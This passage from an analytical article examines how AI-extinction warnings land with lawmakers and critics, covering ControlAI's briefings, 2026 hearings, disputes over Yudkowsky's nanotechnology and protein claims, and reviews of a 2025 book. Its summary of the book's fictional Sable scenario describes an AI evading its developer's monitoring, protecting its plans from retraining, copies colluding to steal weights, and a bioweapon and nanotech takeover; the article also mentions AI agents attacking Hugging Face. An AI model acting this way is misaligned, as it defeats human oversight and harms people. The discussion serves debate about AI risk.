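|---|---|
| Company bosses are hyping AI to raise money | Hinton left Google to warn people, and some employees risked millions of dollars in shares to speak out |
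| ChatGPT is good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones" | Show real examples of worrying behaviour |
| Governments couldn't even clean up social media | That is the reason to act before companies release the technology |
| A company's board would stop a dangerous project | Do boards always prevent harm? |
| An AI would need to be conscious or evil to scheme | It only needs to work out that its developer's strategy doesn't serve its own goal |

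All of these objections concern whether AI is powerful, who is sounding the alarm, or whether anyone could stop it. None is about how an AI would kill people, but García Martínez doesn't focus her pitch on that, so listeners had no such claim to object to. The closest she comes is a Financial Times article about AI and bioweapons, which is among the press articles she has shared with parliamentarians.

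She also recommends a simple pitch because parliamentarians who back a campaign have to explain their reasons to constituents and colleagues in their own words. "AI is grown, not built" is easy to repeat. Yudkowsky's sequence involves proteins, a beaker, a first factory and a jet stream, which an MP would find harder to remember and more awkward to retell on local radio.

### Who signed the statement

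ControlAI ends its briefing by asking lawmakers to sign a public statement. The British version says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called for action on the risk of extinction, and that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security." Signatories ask the government to deliver the binding regulation it has promised.

When ControlAI first showed this statement to MPs and staffers, they said, "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." García Martínez admits that she sometimes believed them. But by May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers she had briefed had signed. She reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that more than 100 parliamentarians from all sides had signed by February 2026.

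A lawmaker's signature is better evidence than a friendly meeting. García Martínez says that parliamentarians are polite and will never tell a visitor that the meeting was a waste of time, so she looks at what they do, such as whether they add their names or introduce her to colleagues. A politician who signs publicly has something to lose if voters or colleagues find the statement silly. The staffers had also made a clear prediction that turned out to be wrong.

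Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to staff alone. MPs made up 42 percent of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35 percent, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22 percent. She doesn't report what share of the briefings led to a signature, and dividing the 100 signatures by the 126 parliamentarians would not give that share. About 24 of the first 70 or so had signed by May 2025. She briefed 50-odd more after that, and even if every one of them had signed, some 20 signatures would remain. Those must have come from people who changed their minds later or whom somebody else had approached.

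She says the first ten signatures were the hardest to get, because early supporters felt they were taking a risk, and that growth was then steady until 40 or 50 had signed. After that, supporters began introducing colleagues, more constituents wrote to their MPs through ControlAI's website, and signatures came faster. Repeating a strange claim seems to become less risky for a lawmaker as other lawmakers repeat it, which is about what one would expect if people judge absurdity partly by watching one another.

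The statement says only that experts have warned about AI causing extinction, which is true. A lawmaker who simply wanted AI regulation could sign it in good conscience, so the signatures don't show that the signatories expect extinction. García Martínez takes a signature as an acknowledgement of the concern, which is probably fair, but that is much weaker than believing that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone.

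We also know little about the lawmakers who stayed away. García Martínez contacted many parliamentarians without an introduction and followed up persistently, but she doesn't say how many never replied. The signatories make up about 6 percent of the more than 1,700 members of the legislatures she worked with. The two thirds of those briefed by May 2025 who didn't sign may have been too busy, disliked regulation or found the whole idea absurd. A lawmaker who deleted the invitation after reading about diamondoid bacteria would not appear in her reports.

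She also attributes the change in mood to outside causes, including sexualised deepfakes that anyone could make and the visible speed of AI progress. So lawmakers might have become easier to persuade regardless of what she said.

The biggest gap is the lack of a comparison, since García Martínez reports no trial of a pitch that names a kill mechanism. She recommends keeping about 80 percent of a pitch the same and experimenting with the rest, but she judges the experiments by watching when people take notes and when their attention wanders. If a third of lawmakers sign after the usual pitch and only a sixth would sign after one built around nanomachines, ControlAI would need about 100 briefings of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting even that large a difference, at the usual 5 percent false-positive rate. That is more than it held in a year and a half, and half of the briefings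 would use a pitch it expected to fail. A smaller, less formal comparison might be possible with staffers, who are franker than their employers and on whom she already tries out new arguments.

### "Sounds like science fiction"

Volunteers have begun to copy the ControlAI method. *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, a guide for people who lobby American legislators about extinction from AI, divides a 30-minute meeting into blocks: two minutes for thanks, five for who is concerned, seven for how AI works, eight for solutions and the rest for questions and a request. It advises volunteers not to lead with doom. It also tells them to show the list of people who signed the CAIS statement and "let the names land".

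The first of eleven "common pushbacks" in the sheet's table is "Sounds like science fiction". The suggested reply is that the warnings come from Nobel laureates and the people building the technology. The volunteer can add that nuclear fission went from a laboratory curiosity to Hiroshima in under seven years.

If volunteers do hear this objection often, they hear it after a pitch that never mentions nanomachines. Leaving out the mechanism would then not be enough to avoid the comparison with science fiction, because the claim that AI could wipe out humanity prompts it on its own. However, the sheet doesn't record how often each objection came up, and an organiser might well have put this one first to help volunteers feel prepared, without having heard it much.

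The sheet also turns one campaigner's experience into general advice. It lists the "1 in 3" figure under 140 briefings, although García Martínez reported it for roughly the first 70. It calls the briefings "congressional", although she held them with British parliamentarians. Volunteers who rely on the figure may therefore expect too many members of Congress to sign.

Others who have met American staffers are less certain. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, about a gathering of the campaign group PauseAI, says volunteers' meetings with congressional staff were hard to evaluate but seemed positive, with useful questions and some signs of interest. The volunteers asked for public statements on extinction risk and a treaty with China to halt the most advanced AI development.

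### Debates and hearings in 2026

ControlAI's campaign had reached the British Parliament by the start of 2026. According to García Martínez, MPs used debates and newspaper articles in December 2025 to call for a prohibition on superintelligence, and asked about extinction risk in committee. In January the House of Lords held two debates on the threat, one specifically about an international moratorium, and peers repeatedly pressed ministers on whether the government would consider a ban. She attended one of the debates and found it very encouraging. This is the campaign's own account, and it doesn't cover what, if anything, the speakers thought a superintelligence would do to people.

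*What Washington says about AGI* (2026), a LessWrong post from January, used the AI model Claude to collect public remarks about AI by members of Congress. Claude found no substantial quotes from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Awareness of AGI was not widespread and did not divide along party lines.

By April, at least one member was asking about extinction without a campaigner prompting him. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a House subcommittee's discussion with company executives and academics. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of Omaar's think tank, said he didn't think AI was going to kill us, but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Crane didn't say how this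 destruction might happen, and Atkinson didn't ask. The other members mostly raised more immediate worries, such as deepfake pornography, sensitive government data and an Anthropic model reportedly able to hack banks. Another Republican, Eric Burlison, praised one company's automated factories as the closest thing to *Star Trek* he had ever seen.

In September, lawmakers' demands for AI regulation grew after two Anthropic researchers said that AI could lead to human extinction in the not-too-distant future, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). This is the clearest case of an extinction warning being followed by calls for law. But the warning came from insiders, and soon after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, so lawmakers had two new reasons for alarm at once.

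Organisers of the Senate's own briefings chose speakers much as ControlAI chooses its names. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reported plans for a bipartisan session on 16 September with Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Two weeks later Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that about a thousand agents had taken part in that attack (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). If companies automate their own research, he said, they will have swarms hundreds of times larger, and people will depend on explanations written by AI to know what is going on. He put the chance of that automation by the end of 2028 at about 50 percent. A senator can follow this argument without knowing any chemistry, because it extrapolates from an attack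 that has already happened.

At the UN Security Council on 23 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic did name a means of mass killing when he cited the misuse of AI to develop biological weapons. He also cited the danger of losing control of advanced models and called poorly managed AI a possible "risk to humanity as a whole" (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). Bengio told the council that the dangers were "real and imminent" (Arab News, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*) and asked for licensing of the most advanced systems (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026).

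The examples had hardly changed since 2023, when the council first met on AI. At that meeting, Jack Clark, another Anthropic founder, warned that a system that helps people understand biology could also help them make biological weapons. The Chinese scientist Zeng Yi warned that AI could cause human extinction because people had found no protection against AI that exploits human weaknesses. The Ukrainian outlet Focus reported both speeches in *ШІ ризикує вимиранням людства*.

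In 2026 governments disagreed about the remedy. Britain's foreign secretary said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, and France wanted an international framework. China's ambassador asked for stronger regulation and emergency procedures. The American adviser Michael Kratsios opposed any global regulator and wanted countries to share good practice instead. President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He objected to international control, and would have done so whichever weapon Amodei had mentioned.

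On 5 October the New York City Council questioned AI companies and some of their former employees. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, thought humanity would more likely than not lose control to AI, which could end in extinction. The Korean site OhmyNews quotes him in *AI 인류 장악 확률 33%* as saying the Hugging Face attack would have been "a federal felony if a human had done it".

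Council members asked about AI that helps people develop weapons and about swarms of agents that hack into systems. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, wanted each company to estimate the chance of the worst case. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she didn't know, and that it made no difference whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 percent, because none of those was remotely acceptable. The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks* adds that an Anthropic representative welcomed "smart regulation". The tension in several exchanges was over the companies' conduct, including Sam Altman's remark that the world should accept some bad things for the sake of the technology's benefits.

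Coxon's claim is similar to the one that drew laughter in March 2023. But he hedged it more than Yudkowsky did, had worked at the companies he was criticising, and could point to an attack that had been in the news all summer. An advocate whose warnings failed to persuade in 2023 would have to account for these differences before blaming the mention of nanomachines.

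## How scientists responded to the diamondoid bacteria claim

People who brief lawmakers mostly leave out nanomachines, so the fullest record of how experts react to them comes from readers of Yudkowsky's writing. In September 2023, a physicist who runs nanoscale simulations and writes as titotal set out to learn what diamondoid bacteria were. The resulting post, *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), appeared on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum and drew replies from Yudkowsky, AI forecasters, and readers with training in materials science. Later that year, titotal wrote a second post about Yudkowsky's claims about proteins.

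### Looking up the phrase

titotal searched Google Scholar for the exact phrase and got no results. An ordinary search turned up a handful of pages, all by Yudkowsky or by people quoting him. The earliest was a tweet of his from 15 September 2021, nine months before he published *AGI Ruin*. titotal guessed that he had coined the phrase to make nanobots feel more real.

"Diamondoid bacteria" sounds technical enough that many readers will assume a nanotechnology expert defined it. If they look it up and find nothing, titotal argued, they will conclude that Yudkowsky is making things up. A cruder phrase such as "killer dust" might have done less harm, since nobody would expect to find it in a journal. At least one reader, Marcel D, reacted as titotal predicted, commenting that he had "long loathed" the term after realising that Yudkowsky had made it up.

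But Yudkowsky made up only the name. Drexler and others had worked on diamond-like nanomachines for decades. Robert Freitas, another theorist of molecular nanotechnology, had even considered replicators that would float in the air, run on sunlight and consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. In one forum discussion a participant credited that idea to Yudkowsky until somebody else pointed to Freitas's paper. A reader who searched for "diamondoid mechanosynthesis" would have found a small but real literature. (Mechanosynthesis means using mechanical force to put atoms exactly where a builder wants them.)

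Another commenter, Andrew Clough, thought titotal focused too much on the word "diamondoid". In ordinary English "-oid" just means that one thing resembles another, and he guessed that perhaps 100,000 people know the chemists' narrower meaning. titotal replied that chemists had used the word in that sense since the 1960s, so giving it a second meaning was sloppy and confusing. Clough is probably right about the general public, but he is wrong about chemists, who are among the people whose trust is at stake.

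### What Philip Moriarty thought

titotal's search for real research led to the nanofactory collaboration, a project that Freitas and Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s. It aimed to build a tiny factory that could copy itself, and its members hoped to sell such factories by 2030. Almost all of them worked on theory. In one simulation a tool lowered a pair of carbon atoms onto a diamond surface and then pulled away, and in four runs out of five the atoms came away with it. titotal compared the problem to laying bricks with a glued hand. A later paper reported that a better simulation left the atoms in place every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

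Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the only experimental team, though he had begun as a critic. The physicist Richard Jones published Moriarty's detailed critique of one of Freitas's schemes on the blog Soft Machines. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* describes a 2005 debate at which Moriarty told supporters of mechanosynthesis that nobody had managed even its most basic step, pulling a single hydrogen atom off a diamond surface. His team spent ten months on diamond, got a few poorly resolved images of the surface, and switched to silicon, which went much better.

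titotal asked Moriarty whether Yudkowsky's scenario was plausible. He answered that we are a very long way from it and that "Marauding swarms of nanobots won't be with us anytime soon." In 1990 IBM researchers had spelled out the company's initials in single xenon atoms. Thirty-three years later, he said, nobody had used the same kind of microscope to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. titotal's own guess was that Drexler's kind of nanotechnology was at least 60 years off at the current rate of research, if it came at all.

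Moriarty was well placed to judge the idea, because he had spent a year trying to make it work. He was also not hostile to this line of research. A Future of Humanity Institute researcher had interviewed him for GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014), part of an investigation into whether nanotechnology could cause a global catastrophe. Open Philanthropy recorded that he was more enthusiastic than Drexler or Jones about the "hard" route, in which researchers place atoms with a microscope probe. Drexler and Jones expected more from the "soft" route, which starts from molecules like those in living things.

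Moriarty's verdict is limited because his evidence concerned microscope probes, while Yudkowsky's AI takes the soft route, ordering proteins by email and having them build the first factory. titotal did consider a protein-based start, but couldn't see how a wobbly biological machine would do better than a precise computer-controlled tip. Moriarty also gave no opinion on whether AI is dangerous, so his answer shows that a leading expert disbelieved the mechanism, but not that he trusted Yudkowsky less on anything else.

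### Human researchers and superintelligent ones

Several commenters thought titotal had answered the wrong question. The post looked mainly at the next decade or so and assumed that AI would not rapidly improve itself. On the day it was published, Kokotajlo replied that it missed "the main cruxes". He agreed that ordinary human science would probably not produce Drexler's machines in our lifetimes, but he thought the important question was whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years.

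He put numbers on his view, and so did titotal:

| Claim | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| A self-copying nanofactory made of diamondoid is possible in principle | about 80% | 0–10% |
| Some self-copying machine well beyond existing life is possible in principle | 95% | above 95%, but with unknown limits |
| A million superintelligences would build one within a few years | about 50% | "my guess would still be no" |
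| If they did, it would be made of diamondoid | about 5% overall | not stated |

Kokotajlo admitted that his 50 percent was a guess and thought titotal was guessing too. They mainly disagreed about laboratories. titotal argued that an AI that relies on people to run its experiments must work at a human pace, and that building an automated laboratory would take years and also require people. Kokotajlo thought people would only do manual work under the AI's direction, and that the laboratory might take less than a year.

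Kokotajlo defended the scenario but gave diamondoid only a 5 percent chance. The model of a source of unknown reliability shows why that matters. Suppose a listener shares his probabilities, starts with 50 percent trust in a speaker, and thinks unreliable speakers would make either claim 10 percent of the time. The listener's trust rises to 83 percent if the speaker says superintelligences would build some kind of nanofactory, but falls to 33 percent if the speaker says they would build a diamondoid one. An advocate therefore gains nothing by specifying diamondoid, even with listeners who accept the rest of the scenario. titotal, who disagreed with Kokotajlo about almost everything else, said his suggested wording, "Some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing", would be vastly better because it would accurately relay what Yudkowsky believes.

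On LessWrong, others argued about how much a failed example should weaken a warning. One commenter imagined a passenger who keeps saying that the ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an engineer shows that the boilers are safe, the passenger says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. The passenger may be right, but a careful listener should now be somewhat less worried. Others replied that the passenger's real theory is sabotage, and exploding the boilers was only one way a saboteur might sink the ship. The first commenter answered that if the ten most convincing ways to sink the ship all turned out not to work, the saboteur's chances would have to be lower, so the failure of one should lower them a little. The argument is sound, though the drop could be very small.

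Another commenter said that Drexler chose diamond as a deliberately difficult test case, not as a necessary step. If so, the failure of the diamond experiments is stronger evidence about diamond than about nanofactories in general.

### The claim about proteins

Yudkowsky joined the discussion on 8 November 2023, saying he had mostly switched to talking about "covalently bonded" bacteria because "diamondoid" "causes people to panic about the lack of currently known mechanosynthesis pathways". titotal answered that the new phrase was worse, since every living bacterium is full of covalent bonds and a reader who looked up the phrase would learn nothing. The switch also drew attention to a claim Yudkowsky had been making for about fifteen years, which titotal disputed in *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents* (2023).

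In a covalent bond, atoms share electrons, and breaking one typically takes hundreds of kilojoules per mole. Breaking a hydrogen bond, in which a slightly positive hydrogen atom attracts a negative atom nearby, takes around 10 kilojoules per mole. Van der Waals forces, which attract any neighbouring atoms to each other, are weaker still. A protein is a chain of amino acids joined by covalent bonds, but the chain is held in its folded shape mostly by weaker attractions, including hydrogen bonds and the tendency of oily parts to cluster away from water. Some proteins, such as the keratin in hair and horn, also have covalent links between sulfur atoms that hold the folds in place.

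In an early essay, Yudkowsky listed proteins held together by van der Waals forces among the flaws that count against the idea that humans were designed. Later, on Twitter and in the questions after his TED talk, he used the same supposed weakness, which he called "static cling" in the talk, to explain how nanomachines could be far tougher than living cells. titotal called the claim about proteins false but considered some versions worse than others. The worst was a comment that human technology had come to use covalent bonds while biology had not. The mildest, which said only that van der Waals forces are much weaker than covalent bonds, was defensible. The versions in between used "instead of" or "rather than", which titotal took to imply that covalent bonds do not hold proteins together. titotal asked whether anyone would say that flesh, instead of a skeleton, holds an animal's body together.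 A commenter replied that the phrasing was odd but the statement was true, because bones without flesh fall apart.

Yudkowsky's defence was that a material breaks at its weakest link, just as steel beams joined with Scotch tape are only as strong as the tape. He was explaining to a general audience that flesh is weaker than diamond for a physical reason, because people naturally imagine that softness is a trade-off for being able to heal. He admitted one qualm, which was that bone contains strong ionic bonds, so its weakness has more to do with flaws and irregularity. He also stopped using the worst version of his explanation, because lignin, the substance that stiffens wood, relies on covalent bonds.

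The defence doesn't justify the wording. titotal wrote a two-sentence replacement, in which long protein chains fold up and various forces, some of them weak, hold them in place, while Drexler's machines could be dense crystals with no weak links. The replacement is barely longer than Yudkowsky's version and makes the same point about toughness. So the error didn't simplify the explanation enough to offset the harm it did with chemists.

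titotal's own post also needed correcting. It counted the bonds in one common protein structure, found that about 90 percent were covalent, and treated this as decisive. An organic chemist who broadly agreed with the post wrote in to object that the count meant little, because a long row of hydrogen bonds can be stronger than a single covalent one. The chemist also said that Yudkowsky was right about some proteins, which keep their shape mostly without covalent bonds. titotal added the comments to the post and rewrote its summary.

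### The gullibility filter

titotal used the protein claim to make a broader argument about who ends up listening to Yudkowsky. It has four steps:

1. People who know chemistry or biology notice the error, as do people who check what they read.
2. They then dismiss everything else he says, and leave.
3. People who neither know nor check don't notice, and stay.
4. So the movement fills up with people who accept anything that sounds scientific.

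If this is right, the claim could do a lot of harm without anyone noticing, by driving away people who know chemistry. Suppose 1,000 newcomers read it and 50 of them know chemistry. If 20 of those 50 leave and nobody else does, the audience shrinks by only 2 percent, and the share who know chemistry falls from 5 percent to about 3. Average opinion in a survey would barely change, but the movement would have lost two in five of the people best able to correct its mistakes.

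It is broadly true that scientists notice the error, but they don't always hold it against Yudkowsky. A commenter with a chemistry degree confirmed titotal's post and was disappointed that nobody had raised the problem sooner. A computational protein engineer thought Yudkowsky's comparison of proteins to spaghetti and static cling was "obviously incorrect as a matter of fact" but a good analogy, and had never taken him to mean that proteins lack covalent bonds. These two people reached opposite judgements of him from the same kind of sentence, so titotal's claim that anybody with a chemistry or biology background will probably dismiss everything else Yudkowsky says is too strong.

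Forum comments can't show how often the second step happens, because people who left in disgust don't comment. The organic chemist may be an example. On another site, where users mock Yudkowsky and his circle, the chemist complained that Yudkowsky had never read a first-year textbook, and seems to have refused to read his longer explanation. But the chemist was already a regular there, so can't have left because of what Yudkowsky said about proteins. Some people also object and stay. leplen complained about the missing physics in *For FAI* but didn't leave. Another commenter in that 2013 thread, who had tried to make a career in molecular nanotechnology, thought that Drexler had the physics right and that Yudkowsky underestimated how long an AI would need. He too was still arguing about AI risk.

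Readers let the claim stand for about fifteen years, which fits the third step. That could also have happened because chemists read the claim charitably, as the protein engineer did. Most people can't check the chemistry in an essay on rationality, and it isn't gullible to trust someone who has been right before.

The fourth step is the weakest. People who stay after a mistake about proteins either don't know much chemistry or don't mind the mistake, but that doesn't mean they will believe anything. If the filter had worked for years as titotal describes, we would expect readers to receive criticism poorly, but their response was mixed. They thanked titotal warmly for the first post. The second drew downvotes, and some commenters accused titotal of misrepresenting what Yudkowsky obviously meant.

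titotal also listed mistakes that Yudkowsky had made in quantum physics and economics, to show that the protein claim was not an isolated slip. A physics graduate replied that the average physics textbook contains several errors of the kind titotal had found in the quantum physics. This is a fair point about evidence. If reliable and unreliable authors make a kind of error equally often, finding one should not change a reader's trust. It is less of a defence for a claim that an author repeats for fifteen years, since a reliable author has more chances to find out.

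Titotal's argument implies that Yudkowsky's sentence about diamondoid bacteria would make chemistry graduates trust him less and make almost no difference to anyone else. Nobody has tested this prediction. Researchers could show the original sentence to some readers and titotal's replacement to others, then ask how much they trust the writer on an unrelated subject.

### Strangeness, error or invented term

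Few of the people who responded in writing explained how their objection affected their view of AI risk, and those who rejected the warning outright had other reasons to distrust Yudkowsky.

| Who objected | Main objection | View of the wider warning |
|---|---|---|
| leplen | Physics that speakers skipped | Still thought an AI could take control |
| Marcel D | The invented term | Not stated |
| titotal | The term, the feasibility and the protein claim | Said the first post was about one method, not AI risk as a whole |
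| The organic chemist | The protein claim | Already on a forum hostile to Yudkowsky |
| Émile Torres | The phrase itself | Rejected it |

According to titotal, Torres cited "diamondoid bacteria" as a reason to dismiss AI risk and called it "patently ridiculous". This is the clearest case of the phrase being used against the whole warning. But Torres is a philosopher who already opposed the warning, so chemistry probably had little to do with the dismissal, and the phrase was a convenient target. Torres still takes the subject seriously as an ethical question, and published a journal article in 2025 on whether extinction by superintelligence would be wrong.

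A milder response is better evidence of spillover. Jessica Wen, who had studied materials science, thanked titotal and asked for similar examinations of other ways AI might soon cause doom. She wrote that she would be surprised if this were the only threat that engineering obstacles made very unlikely in practice. The failed nanomachine scenario had made her more doubtful about scenarios that did not involve nanomachines. Kokotajlo told her she was drawing the wrong conclusion. He said Yudkowsky had guessed, as an amateur, how to make nanotechnology, and that a bad guess was very little evidence about what a million superintelligences could do. He added that people in the nineteenth century could not have guessed how to build an aeroplane, though some could have predicted that one would fly.

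Each cause needs a different fix. Yudkowsky could drop the invented term without losing anything, and he did, though his first replacement repeated the error about proteins. He could correct that error in two sentences. Neither change would have satisfied leplen, who complained eight years before the phrase existed and said nothing about proteins, or Wen, who doubted the engineering. Even with the wording fixed, the claim would still be a prediction about what a superintelligence could invent, and chemists have no experiment to check it against.

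## How reviewers responded to a scenario built on engineered disease

Two years after titotal's posts, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which tells a longer story about how an AI might kill everyone. This time the AI's first weapon was a virus. The book came out on 16 September 2025, reached the New York Times bestseller list, and was reviewed in newspapers, political magazines and medical journals. The reviews are a rough natural test of whether nanomachines were the main reason Yudkowsky's warnings sounded like science fiction. If they were, a story built on disease should have drawn that complaint less often, and critics should have argued about something else.

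### The Sable scenario

The story takes up three chapters in the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and SuperSummary's study guide to the book summarizes each one. A company called Galvanic trains an AI, Sable, and sets it to work on hard mathematical problems for 16 hours on 200,000 GPUs. During the night, Sable begins to reason in a way that Galvanic's monitoring software can't follow. It concludes that it could achieve more outside the company's control, and arranges for its plans to survive the next round of training. Once Galvanic sells Sable to corporate customers, copies of it start cooperating. They steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, and obtain computers through theft, fraud or blackmail.

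Sable then has a specialised version of itself design a virus, which escapes from a virology institute in San Francisco. Infection feels like a mild cold, but about a month later it causes 12 kinds of cancer, and existing drugs treat only eight of them. Within six months a tenth of the world's population is dead. People give a smaller version of Sable every GPU on Earth so that it can design a cure for each patient, and robots take over the jobs of the dead.

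The virus doesn't make humanity extinct. In his review on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explains that Sable avoids releasing something deadlier because Sable couldn't survive without people to maintain the data centres. AI Impacts had raised the same problem, and Yudkowsky and Soares get around it with a disease that kills slowly and makes the survivors depend on the AI. An advocate who retells only this part describes a terrible pandemic but still has to explain how everyone dies.

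### Nanotechnology in the last chapter

The book's explanation still involves nanotechnology. Three years after leaving Galvanic's laboratory, Sable learns how to improve itself safely and quickly becomes a superintelligence. In about a week it develops "neo-ribosomes", tiny factories that outdo the protein-building ribosomes in living cells. It uses them to make self-copying molecular machines from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, the same four elements as Yudkowsky's diamondoid bacteria. The machines may double in number as often as once an hour.

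The authors think the superintelligence would probably kill people deliberately, but they also describe ways everyone could die as a side effect. Fusion reactors might multiply until their waste heat boiled the oceans, or solar collectors might cover the farmland.

Yudkowsky and Soares made the chemistry easier to defend. They describe "tiny molecular machines with the strength of diamond", which nobody would mistake for an established scientific term. According to SuperSummary, the neo-ribosomes are better than natural ones because they can work with molecules that contain *more* covalent bonds, which avoids the wording titotal objected to. The book also introduces the machines after two chapters of hacking, fraud and disease, whereas *AGI Ruin* introduced them within a few sentences. If inferential distance explains the loss of trust, less trust should be lost with the new order.

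The authors end the story by saying that its details are illustrations and only the ending is a prediction. They compare it to a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. You can't predict its moves, they write, but it is "an easy call" that you will lose. This is close to Yudkowsky's old lower-bound argument, in plainer words. Barnett and colleagues were not satisfied, and complained that the authors offered parables and a story about a fictional AI where readers would expect evidence.

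Disease comes first in the story and nanotechnology later, but two reviewers picked out the nanotechnology. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine Asterisk and worries about superintelligence herself, thought parts of the takeover story sounded plausible, "even if it does also include the Yudkowsky classic" about molecular machines. Her review, *More Was Possible*, mainly argues that the authors' conclusions have hardly changed since 2008, although AI has changed completely. Its last line describes their beliefs as "fixed, resilient, with the strength of diamond". The example hurt Yudkowsky's credibility with her somewhat because she had heard it so often before.

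The other was Jakub Kraus, a journalist who used to work at the Center for AI Policy. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal and security site Lawfare, Kraus (2025) accepted that an AI could greatly speed up research with simulations and better laboratories. But he thought that inventing self-copying factories "might still be far from a piece of cake", especially for an AI only moderately smarter than people. titotal and Kokotajlo had argued over much the same point. Alexander mentions nanotechnology without objecting to it, writing in his summary that Sable stops needing people once it has enough robots and factories or invents nanotechnology, whichever happens first.

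### Three reviewers who called it science fiction

Alexander wrote that the scenario sounds like "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi". He accepts that any story about superintelligence will sound like science fiction, but wants it to resemble *The Martian* more than *Star Wars*. His main complaint is about "parallel scaling", a technique in the story that makes Sable much smarter when it runs on more GPUs. He argues that the authors should defend the technique if they think it is likely, because it would be their main disagreement with more moderate people. Otherwise, he can't see why they included it, except to rig the story in their favour.

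Alexander also thinks the plot has too many twists, including stolen cryptocurrency, a secret copy of Sable in North Korea, bioweapons and AI boyfriends. Each one gives readers a chance to decide that the whole story sounds crazy. If a reader gives each of six independent twists an 80 percent chance, the chance of all six is about 26 percent. The virus is one of the twists he lists, and he doesn't treat it as less believable than the others.

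He had a stake in the comparison because he worked on AI 2027, a rival scenario in which companies gradually hand over power to a misaligned AI for ordinary business reasons. He still recommended the book to general readers as an introduction, though he puts the chance of catastrophe below 25 percent.

James Ball's review in The Spectator, *The end is nigh* (2025), was much harsher, calling the book a blend of "third-rate sci-fi", weak technical analysis and bad geopolitics. Ball joked that the virus was a "mega-cancer", but his argument was about other parts of the book. He thought it explained current AI well but skipped over how that could lead to an AI able to kill everyone, and why safeguards would fail. He also thought the book's proposed ban on superintelligence, which governments would enforce with military strikes, could start a nuclear war. Less than a month earlier, Paul Wood had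 called it "an important book", also in The Spectator.

In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, Gareth Watkins (2025) of the New Statesman called the book "science-fiction as much as it is polemic", but he didn't mean this as an insult, and he thought the Sable chapters were its best. He instead disliked Yudkowsky, whom he considers an unserious person with an overwhelming fear of death. He said he couldn't tell whether AI would one day kill everyone.

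None of the three argued that an AI could not design such a virus. leplen objected that the physics of nanotechnology looked wrong, whereas Alexander objects that too much happens in the scenario.

Some other critics found the whole idea strange without singling out Sable's plot. Jacob Aron of New Scientist called the argument "fatally flawed" and wanted people to focus on "problems of science fact" such as climate change. In Wired, Steven Levy said his gut feeling was that the book's scenarios were "too bizarre to be true", but admitted that he couldn't be sure they were wrong. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, endorsed the book. He doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction, but thought his doubt "may reflect a failure of imagination on my part". Levy and Shanahan both noticed the absurdity heuristic in their own reactions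 and gave it less weight.

### Parables, reputation and certainty

Many of the harshest remarks concerned parts of the book outside the engineered-disease scenario, such as the fables that open most chapters. One is about alien birds that care how many stones are in their nests. Stephen Marche, in the New York Times, complained of "weird, unhelpful parables" and said the book "reads like a Scientology manual" (quoted in Book Marks' *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). Grace Byron of the Washington Post thought the fables sometimes read "like gibberish", and found the instructions vague and the arguments belabored (Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?* reprints much of her review). Even a sympathetic critic, in Transformer's *Book Review*, thought the book should be a wake-up call but called it "such a chore to read".

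Marche's review is also weak evidence about the scenario because it makes a factual error about the book. Marche said that the authors don't define superintelligence or intelligence, but Steven Adler, who writes about AI, pointed out that they define them on pages 4 and 20. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz passed on Adler's correction in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*.

Yudkowsky's reputation hurt him too. Byron and Watkins both mention Roko's Basilisk, a notorious idea from his forum about a future AI that punishes people who failed to help create it. Ball and Watkins bring up his Harry Potter fan fiction, and Ball adds that it inspired the leader of a cult accused of several murders. Critics fear this kind of spillover from old, strange ideas to a new warning. But none of these three reviewers mentions diamondoid bacteria, and only the Truthdig article uses Yudkowsky's old nanotechnology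 prediction against him.

Other reviewers objected to the reasoning. Adam Becker wrote in The Atlantic that the authors "are just wrong" and rely on "shaky analogies". The libertarian magazine Reason published the fullest case against the argument, in a review that never discusses Sable. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* disputes the authors' definition of intelligence as predicting and steering the world. The reviewer argues that an economist can understand markets without directing them, so a machine that predicts well need not act. The reviewer also expects markets, societies and ecosystems to constrain any AI that tried to steer them, and calls the proposed ban "astoundingly casual authoritarianism".

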